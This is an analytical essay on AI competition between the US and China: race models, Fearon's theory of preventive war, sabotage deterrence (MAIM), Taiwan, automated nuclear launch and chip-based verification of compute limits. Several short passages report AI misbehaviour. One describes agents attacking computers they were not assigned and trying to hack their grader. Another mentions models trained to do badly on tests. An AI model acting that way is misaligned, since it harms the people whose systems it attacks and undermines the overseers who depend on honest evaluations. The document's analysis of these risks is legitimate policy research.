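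Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40 percent gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. AI could seek power without escaping control, so the survey doesn't measure that risk directly. Racing's effect is easier to predict: it raises the risk because developers have less time to find and fix problems, move staff and computing power away from safety research, and have more reason to hide their work from outsiders who might spot mistakes.

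The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers each consider releasing an unsafe system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent.

The main reply is that falling behind a hostile state would be worse. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, show how a government could reach this conclusion. In their example, the government thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either dominate the government's country or lose control of the system. If the government considers domination as bad as extinction, it will go ahead.

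The argument for racing to prevent foreign domination is much weaker if extinction is worse than domination. Suppose racing lowers the chance of domination from 50 to 20 percent but raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 20 percent. Racing is then worthwhile only if extinction is less than three times as bad as domination. Domination would be much less bad than extinction if later generations could end it, but a regime with superintelligence might be able to stay in power indefinitely.

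Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a different case for racing in June 2024. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for a few months to study a dangerous system. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this idea some support. When capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by hostility, so a team that is far ahead can be careful and still win.

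But the lead that matters in the model is the one over the nearest competitor. Three American companies are competing to build the best AI, so the leading one could lose its place to an American rival long before China caught up. The United States could use its lead over China to improve safety only if the companies agreed to slow down together or the government made them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would make them, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people intend. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to wait while the United States builds a system that could disarm it.

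### Is China racing?

American politicians and companies often speak of a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that policymakers and most think tanks in Washington have adopted this winner-takes-all view.

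There is less evidence that the Chinese government is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that it doesn't publicly talk or act as if it were trying to get there first, and that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American technology companies have an interest in this story because they can use fear of China to argue against regulation.

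The Chinese government's public silence is weak evidence that it isn't racing to build superintelligence, since a government that wanted to win might keep its plans secret. Stronger evidence is that Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which a government that expected superintelligence to bring global dominance would have reason to stop. However, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. China's chip shortage also makes its intentions hard to judge, because a state that can't get enough computing power will look unhurried even if it is trying its hardest.

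China is competing hard to develop and use AI but probably hasn't committed to being first to superintelligence. American policy isn't consistent with an all-out race either, since the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China.

Talk of a race could start one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss the concern that such talk creates mistrust and makes cooperation harder, even if the other side doesn't race in response. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played American officials who learn of a large Chinese programme to build artificial general intelligence. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations, and considered giving AI companies access to sensitive government data. They also debated whether to believe the technical claims behind the Chinese timetable. Role-players don't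 face real budgets or voters, but the exercise suggests that an announcement alone could speed up American development.

### Competition between companies

Companies are more clearly racing than governments are. In 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60 hours a week, which he said they needed to do to win the race to artificial general intelligence. Longer hours don't by themselves make AI less safe, since some of the extra time can go into testing.

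Anthropic's decisions in 2026 only partly fit the race models. It lost sales by withholding Mythos Preview from general release in April, but a company that is ahead risks less by waiting, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts.

Competition may have encouraged Anthropic to release Fable 5 when it did, but the flaw that Amazon's researchers found in its safeguards doesn't prove that the company rushed, because even careful testers miss things. Anthropic added a stricter filter before Fable 5 returned, accepting a less useful product in exchange for more safety, as a team in the race model does when it raises s. But it did so only after the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.6 at officials' request.

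The model does not include government pressure, so only a team's own fear of disaster makes it careful. A US regulator that held all American developers to the same safety standard could remove much of their incentive to skimp on safety to get ahead of each other, but it could not impose that standard on developers in China.

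## How a race could lead to war

A state that expects to lose the AI race could attack its rival instead of trying to catch up. It might hack into the rival's projects, bomb its data centres or start a wider war while it still has a good chance of winning. War leaves both sides poorer, so whether an attack could ever make sense depends on why states fight at all.

### Why states miss a better deal

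Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that two states could always avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing in advance on whatever a war would settle. In his example, two people can divide $100 peacefully, or each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both should prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

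Suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Any deal that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> is then better for both states than war. The costs of war create this bargaining range, so the range is wider when a war would be more destructive.

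Rational states fight only if something keeps them from finding such a deal or sticking to it. Fearon thinks this happens mainly for two reasons. The first is private information: states have reason to hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. The second is a commitment problem, in which one side will later be strong enough to break the deal and can't credibly promise not to. He is less convinced that states fight because they can't divide the thing in dispute, such as a throne, since they can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on another issue.

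Private information can make both sides too confident. If both people in the example are sure they would win, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing Japan's war plan would have helped Russia defeat Japan. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

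### The condition for preventive war

A commitment problem can cause war even if both states agree exactly on who is stronger. A rising state may promise to be generous later so that its rival doesn't attack while it is still weak, but once it is strong, it has no reason to keep that promise. The declining state may then start a preventive war to stop its rival from growing stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining state need not expect an invasion, because the peace terms it would have to accept later can be reason enough to attack. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could push Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, out of the Balkans. Russia could not credibly promise restraint.

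In his model, two states divide something worth 1 a year, and the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance from next year on, and c is the declining state's cost of war. δ is the weight a state gives to next year compared with this year, so at δ = 0.9 a gain next year counts nine tenths as much as the same gain now.

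If δ is 0.9 and the rising state's chance of winning increases from 0.5 to 0.8, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01c. War then seems worthwhile whenever its cost, c, is less than 22 times the yearly stake. That limit is too high because the formula assumes that the rising state will later demand p₂ + c(1 − δ), which is more than the whole stake once c exceeds 2.

The correct limit on c comes from comparing what war and peace are worth to the declining state. At δ = 0.9, the stake is worth 10 over all future years. An even chance of winning it is worth 5, so war now is worth 5 − c. If the declining state keeps the peace, its rival can offer at most all of this year's stake, worth 1. When c is above 2, the rival takes everything from next year on, so peace is worth at most 1 in total. The declining state therefore gains from war only if c is below 4, or 40 percent of the stake's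 total value.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning grows from 0.5 to 0.8 over ten years, at three percentage points a year, the left side of the condition is negative every year, so the rising state can offset each year's small shift with concessions in the same year. If the chance starts at 0.5, it must rise by more than about 5.6 percentage points within a year before war can be worthwhile.

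AI-driven research could cause such a jump if it produced years of progress in a few months. But the jump has to be in a state's chance of winning a war, which should change more slowly than AI itself because factories still have to build the weapons.

Commitment problems also arise when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose whoever attacks first in the $100 example has a 75 percent chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $55, so each side needs at least $55 to be content with peace, and $100 isn't enough for both. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies both preventive wars and these pre-emptive attacks.

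AI-assisted hacking might create a first-strike advantage if it let an attacker blind the enemy's forces for a few hours. But hacking can also make attackers more cautious. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon observes that commanders who can't be sure their own systems are free of intruders will have less confidence in any complicated operation.

### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons make war between major powers far more destructive. Suppose a conventional war would do 1 unit of damage to the declining state and a nuclear war would do 100, ten times the value of everything in dispute. With the same numbers as before, the state gains from attacking only if the expected damage is below 4, which means the chance of nuclear escalation must be below about 3 percent. A leader who planned to bomb a nuclear power's territory could hardly be that confident that the war would stay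 conventional.

Nuclear weapons also make the shift in power smaller. If AI can't defeat a well-protected nuclear deterrent, a state with better AI gains less ability to coerce a nuclear rival. If AI raised the rising state's chance of winning from 0.5 to only 0.55, its rival wouldn't benefit from preventive war, however small the losses from fighting.

But the model measures the cost of war relative to what is at stake. If a state valued the stake 50 times as highly because it believed its independence was in danger, the same nuclear war would cost 2 instead of 100, which is below the limit of 4. A state that believes AI will be decisive could therefore find war attractive even if that belief is wrong.

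*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might persuade rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival would be unsure whether AI can give anyone such power, whether the United States will get it first, and whether the United States would use it that way. If a Chinese leader put these chances at 40, 50 and 25 percent, the overall chance of such a threat would be only 5 percent, which would make preventive war a poor response.

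The last of those figures would be hard to lower. America's present behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and a later president might have different aims. Patell and Guest add that a state with aggressive plans could choose to look peaceful, despite the drawbacks, until it had the advantage.

### When a preventive attack is likely

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine when states might attack over artificial general intelligence. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the research identifies four main influences:

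- how large, fast and lasting the expected shift in power is
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The danger of war is greatest if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the state that gains them first to keep them. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

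*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* analyses three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from getting one. This is plausible because a state with a monopoly knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it in the attack. A state that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent over a danger it can only guess at.

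History suggests that even a state with a monopoly would hesitate to attack a rival to keep it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. In the early 1960s American officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites, but the government decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

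Others think war is more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. The disagreement is largely about how sudden and lasting an AI advantage would be. A low estimate of the risk is more convincing for the near future, since a state can't easily justify war with a nuclear power over software whose military value hasn't been demonstrated.

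Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leaves governments unprepared for losing control of AI. According to Clark, advisers who explain how powerful AI may become could help leaders prepare for it, but could also give them a reason to attack. The temptation to attack would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues compare that situation to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

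### Why rivals misjudge each other's AI

A security dilemma exists when steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. They arm in response, and the first state ends up no safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI fits this description well, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's.

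AI strength is also hard to measure. Sarah Kreps notes in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection that progress is embedded in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders cannot count the way they count missiles. Public measures also give different results, with American and Chinese models looking nearly equal in Arena's user votes but far apart on the Artificial Analysis index. If each side relied on the measure that made it look stronger, both could enter a crisis expecting to win.

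Overconfidence has to be large to cause war. In Fearon's $100 example, a deal is impossible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent. Secret cyberattacks could help create that much overconfidence. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems. The enemy couldn't reveal the break-in to show its strength, because the victim would then repair the damage.

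A rival of the United States could also feel threatened by a private company's AI model that the US government didn't order and doesn't control. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's success as a sign of American state power.

Kreps concludes that the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence arrives is the most dangerous. She argues that governments would have less time to misjudge each other if progress were quick, and open enough for them to follow. Advanced AI might then help them simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, thinks speed is the danger because developers in a hurry neglect safety and security.

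Fearon's theory gives Brundage another argument, because openness reduces private information. But faster progress makes the commitment problem worse, since the balance of power shifts further each year. It helps only if it shortens the period of uncertainty without suddenly making one side much stronger. Governments could agree to be more open without speeding up progress, although the state with more to hide would have less reason to agree.

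### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises the idea as follows: any state that aggressively sought sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals, and because states would know this, none would try.

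A rival would start by spying. If it found a dangerous project, it could recruit an employee or use hackers to secretly sabotage a model's training. Next, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Its last resort would be to bomb the data centre.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including this one, and found that such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ. The most important difference here is timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on its spies' reports, while the rival may appear to be doing ordinary commercial research.

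States would have to decide which AI projects are dangerous enough to sabotage, without a clear threshold. Suppose spies recognise 90 percent of dangerous projects but also mistake 10 percent of harmless ones for dangerous. If 5 of 100 large projects were dangerous, the spies would flag four or five of them, along with nine or ten harmless ones. If states sabotaged every flagged project, about two thirds of their targets would be harmless.

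Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about AI systems that do AI research without people, and this could serve as a threshold for acting against a rival. But companies may approach it gradually. Anthropic, for example, has let Claude lead a growing share of its research, and no particular share clearly marks when a rival should act. A vague threshold could still deter the most extreme projects, since their owners would know they had crossed any reasonable line.

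**Hidden or dispersed facilities.** Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, and spies can probably get inside the companies that use them. Brundage reports that independent experts at RAND found that leading AI companies are years away from reliably defending against skilled state attackers. Hendrycks and his co-authors can therefore reasonably assume that rivals would learn about major projects and could disrupt some of them.

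Saboteurs might be able to delay an AI project but not stop it. If a developer spreads its chips evenly over ten sites and saboteurs have an 80 percent chance of disabling each, they will disable all ten only 11 percent of the time. On average they will leave two sites running, and a three-month training run will take fifteen months. Such a delay could decide a close race, but the developer would keep its methods and its copies of earlier models.

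Dispersing data centres, hardening them and building in redundancy would also help prevent war, according to the research that Clark describes, because a state is less likely to attack if it expects the attack to fail. MAIM instead requires each state to leave its projects vulnerable so that its rivals' threats work. A state that hardened its data centres purely for safety might seem to be preparing to break out of the arrangement.

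*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of attack between great powers as a way to enforce limits on AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Sabotage could lead to a larger conflict, even by accident. Training runs sometimes fail because of ordinary faults, and during a crisis a government might blame a rival for such a failure. A victim of secret sabotage also can't deter further attacks by threatening retaliation if it doesn't know who was responsible.

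Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing these dangers by agreeing on which responses count as more severe than others, and by building large AI data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply more broadly that no superpower would let a rival turn its AI lead into lasting dominance, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them. In their view, governments can only choose how orderly those threats will be. They also argue that promises of restraint can't replace deterrence, because states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

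This reply is persuasive for spying and secret hacking. The Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, and it soon rebuilt what it had lost. The reply is much weaker for missile strikes on Chinese or American soil, which would risk the war the threat is supposed to prevent.

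A threat of sabotage also has to be believable even if states rarely carry it out. In Root's simplest game, mutual sabotage slows both countries down but does not lead to restraint. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette's work at the low end. If Burdette is right, states will doubt that a rival would ever bomb a data centre, and only milder forms of sabotage will deter them.

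### Taiwan

A dispute over Taiwan is probably the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. China claims the island, where factories make most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

AI gives China a new reason to consider attacking Taiwan, because a war or blockade would cut off Taiwanese chips to the United States. If American compute doubles every nine months, losing all new chips for 18 months would leave the United States with about a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. The actual loss would be smaller, because some advanced chips are made elsewhere. American export controls have reduced what China itself would lose, because they already limit how many of the best chips its companies can buy.

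China couldn't expect to keep Taiwan's chip factories running if it seized them, because they depend on foreign equipment, parts and engineers. It would also lose much of its trade and risk nuclear war. Its claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, so competition over AI seems more likely to affect the timing of a war than to be its main cause. Chinese leaders might act sooner if they expected AI to strengthen American forces, or wait if they expected it to help their own forces more.

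In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon suggests that AI could improve China's targeting and so help it destroy American aircraft, ships and bases in the western Pacific at the start of a war. These are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. The United States could respond by spreading out its forces and moving them often, but this takes time, so China's advantage would be greatest just after its targeting improved. Fearon guesses that AI will generally favour defence, because attackers expose themselves when they move. An army invading Taiwan, for example, would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea.

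### Automated nuclear decisions

An AI race could also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. If missiles, drones and cyberattacks move faster, a government may want machines to assess an attack and perhaps respond to it. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground and fears an enemy could destroy its weapons before anyone could order a launch.

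A partial precedent is the Soviet system nicknamed the "dead hand", which was built to make sure the country could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership broke off, a few officers in a bunker could order a launch. Such a system can make a crisis safer, because leaders who know that retaliation is certain can wait before responding to a warning, but it becomes very dangerous if something other than an attack can trigger it.

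In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. If a warning system gives one convincing false alarm every ten years and officers recognise 95 percent of them, the chance of a mistaken launch over 50 years is about 23 percent. A system that launched automatically would probably launch by mistake within the first decade or two.

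An AI system that gave a false alarm only once in a thousand years would be safer even without an officer, with a risk of about 5 percent over 50 years. But nobody could confirm such a low rate without centuries of data. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make more rational decisions than frightened people, but warn that it could miss things people grasp intuitively, repeat its designers' biases or be deceived by an enemy.

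The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* questions the fear that AI will start a nuclear war, which it traces partly to old television and film plots. A government could keep its promise and still be in danger if a president had five minutes to decide whether to launch and only an AI system's assessment to rely on.

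Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, even with better AI. He is more worried about an intense crisis or a war that has already begun, in which each side fears the other is about to strike first. That fear can push leaders to act quickly even if neither side could destroy the other's weapons.

### Smaller wars

Most research on AI and war concerns great powers, but they can also be drawn into wars that others start. Kempkey and colleagues studied how this could happen in civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. They break the risk down into a chain:

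great-power wars = smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × share in which de-escalation fails

Suppose 20 smaller wars begin in a decade, a fifth of them draw in great powers on opposing sides, a tenth of those escalate dangerously, and attempts to calm the situation fail one time in twenty. The chance of a great-power war that decade would be roughly 2 percent. If AI raised each of the last three shares by half, the chance would more than triple, to nearly 7 percent. Nobody knows the true values, but the example shows how several modest increases can multiply into a large one.

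AI could raise these shares. During the Cold War, a superpower could often restrain the side it supported, or deny involvement, while leaders spent hours or days deciding what to do. Autonomous weapons and faster operations leave less time for this. Fake videos and other AI-made propaganda can also make it harder to find out who attacked whom. But AI might also help governments verify reports and manage crises.

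Kempkey and colleagues consider several current situations dangerous. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, have opposing great-power backers for the first time. Six foreign states are involved in Sudan's war, and Russian and American naval forces operate near each other in the area. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. No proxy war during the Cold War led to a direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded.

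The study makes a good case that smaller wars deserve more attention, but it can't establish how much they add to the risk of great-power war. It rates the probability that a danger will rise but doesn't estimate by how much, and it doesn't calculate the risk of great-power war from other causes. Its conclusions also depend on smaller states and armed groups getting access to capable AI.

According to the study, smaller wars will probably speed up military competition in AI, because armies copy what works on the battlefield. The same experience could reduce misjudgement between great powers. Generals who have watched jamming defeat a drone are less likely to overrate their own drones, provided their rivals' secret versions aren't much better.

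## What could make the competition more stable

Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, describes several ways a country can discourage an attack on its AI projects. It can protect them so well that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival and offer it benefits from peace. Because threats of retaliation work poorly against secret sabotage, most of the proposals below rely on protection, reassurance or agreed limits.

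### Reassuring a rival

A state may fear that a rival with much better AI will end its independence. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce this fear by deciding not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made that easy, and by giving them reason to trust that decision. They argue that this restraint would serve the United States' own interests, since a preventive war against the United States would do it great harm even if it won.

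The United States could reassure its rivals better with a deposit it would forfeit by attacking them than with a gesture that only requires a sacrifice up front. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to any American government, and dominating its rivals later is worth another 100 to an aggressive one. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 for a gesture that prevents war, but an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 120, so rivals couldn't tell from the gesture which kind of government made it. If attacking meant forfeiting a deposit worth 110, even an aggressive government would gain more by leaving its rivals alone.

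| Measure | What a rival could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave | The published rules, and any change to them | Training doesn't reliably make models follow the rules, and whoever holds the weights can retrain them |
| Make presidents consult Congress before a first strike, and tell it about all covert action | Public laws | Presidents have often used force without asking Congress first |
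| Keep many American AI chips in a country that Washington doesn't control, and use them remotely | Chips that the host could seize or destroy | The United States might take them back by force |
| Build weapons that can fire only at an attacker | The design, if inspectors may examine it | Engineers don't yet know how to build in such limits reliably |

The deposit of chips is the most interesting of these measures because the United States could keep using them indefinitely, unlike money held by a third party. But the host would have to be willing to act against the United States. A Gulf state that relies on American protection probably wouldn't be, and the United States would be unlikely to put its best chips anywhere less friendly. Patell and Guest also point out that AI could make a country so rich that a deposit that looks enormous today would seem trivial later.

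Ordinary promises are weaker still, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking one made to an enemy. Some measures could backfire; for instance, a new American policy on AI-designed weapons might convince China that such weapons will soon exist.

A rival may still stay at peace, because it needs only enough confidence in American restraint to see war as the worse risk. If a Chinese leader puts the chance of an American threat to China's survival at 5 percent, measures that halve the leader's doubts about American intentions would lower it to 2.5 percent. The measures need to last only until China catches up. Patell and Guest accept that they would do little to reassure a leader who was sure that the United States would soon have overwhelming power and wanted to use it.

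### Riding out a rival's lead

A state that can survive a temporary disadvantage has less reason to attack before it falls behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to quickly counter an enemy's new AI-enabled forces. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when both superpowers built nuclear forces that could ride out a surprise attack and still retaliate, so their leaders didn't have to launch at the first warning.

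Quick countermeasures can remove a state's incentive for preventive war. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, a declining state could gain from attacking only if its rival's chance of winning would rise by more than about 5.6 percentage points within a year. If the rival's new AI would raise that chance by 10 points, but countermeasures held the rise to 5, the declining state would no longer gain from attacking.

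Rideout is easier to start than any of the other proposals because it needs no treaty or trust. It also works whoever is ahead, but it is safer if both sides adopt it. If the United States hardened its data centres against sabotage while it was ahead, China would lose a relatively mild way of slowing a project it feared, and might consider more violent ones.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout doesn't try to limit the pace of AI development, so it does little to prevent a developer from losing control of its own system, but it could make the consequences less severe. RAND argues that as damaging AI incidents become more common, the ability to manage them may become a national advantage. A country whose power grid and banks can survive a rogue AI system can keep using AI after an accident that makes other countries shut theirs off.

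### What verification would have to show

States that distrust each other will want proof that a rival is keeping to an agreement. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the compute used to train any model. Each would have to check what the other's known data centres were doing and whether it had any secret ones. Satellites and electricity records can help find large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

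Limits on what a model can do are harder to check than limits on compute. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. An inspector who examined the model and its code closely enough to rule this out would learn how to build a similar model.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons are easier to limit because they need distinctive facilities that matter little to the wider economy. Inspectors can count missile silos without learning much about a country's banks or car factories. Civilian and military AI, by contrast, often use the same models, chips and data centres. Claude writes software for companies and reportedly also ran in the Pentagon's Maven system during the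 war on Iran. An inspector looking for military uses of such a model would have to search through commercial secrets as well as military ones.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI as a whole. A cartel of leading states and companies would require military systems to have features that others can check, such as special hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

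This proposal would help most with systems that a state is willing to reveal, such as drones it wants an enemy to recognise as armed. A state that wants to hide a military model can leave off the watermark and run the model in a commercial data centre. The proposal also relies on companies that already disagree with their own governments about military use, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

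### Guarantees built into chips

Special chips might let states check each other without revealing their secrets. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a design that would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a small second chip called a guarantee processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret key inside and can also destroy the AI chip.
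2. All data going into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which records what kind of work the chip does.
3. The guarantee processor uses the secret key to sign statements about that work. An inspector can check from the signature that a statement came from a genuine device.
4. Guarantee processors in thousands of devices combine their records into one statement, such as that a model took less than an agreed amount of compute. The inspector doesn't see the code, the data or the exact amount.
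5. If the owners or their governments agree, the guarantee processors can also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training run that has no licence. A chip that misses a regular update, perhaps every three months, stops working.

Suppose the agreed limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer that trains a model on 10,000 H200s for 90 days, at 40 percent of their top speed, uses about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The chips would show that the model was under the limit. Another 90 days of training would exceed the limit, and the chips could stop the run before it finished.

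The same chips could ease the fear of domination. A leading country could let its rival run a copy of its best model on sealed chips in the rival's territory. The rival would have private access that the leader couldn't withdraw, but it couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards. The chips could also block very large training runs unless several states approved them.

No such system is ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure and to support only simple rules. Building an enclosure that can resist a determined government is especially difficult, because engineers can't prove that a physical barrier is secure the way they can sometimes prove that software is correct. The chips also wouldn't solve the problem of models that perform badly on purpose, because an accurately reported test score could still be misleading.

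States would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. China has similar worries about chips, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shut-off functions in the H20. Nvidia denied the allegations. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure.

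Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices to look for tampering. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one if 1,000 had been tampered with. This is a useful check on a state that wants to train a large model in secret, because it would need thousands of tampered devices. But a single tampered device may be enough to steal a model, and inspectors would have only a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

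AI chips already in use are another gap because they have no guarantee processor. If the world's compute doubles every nine months and every new AI chip has a guarantee processor from now on, the older chips will provide about a sixteenth of total compute after three years. They will still have as much computing power as all the AI chips in the world today, so governments would have to register them and watch for secret stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to do much of this work, as they do for nuclear weapons.

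Using chips to verify agreements is the most promising long-term answer to distrust between states, because it could show whether a state is complying without revealing much else. It can't yet support an agreement that would fail if one side cheated. Simpler checks, such as confirming roughly where chips are, could come sooner.

### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed combining slower AI development with tight controls on China (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within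 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

Under one proposal, developers would take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help because some of this coordination could be illegal. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

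In November, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

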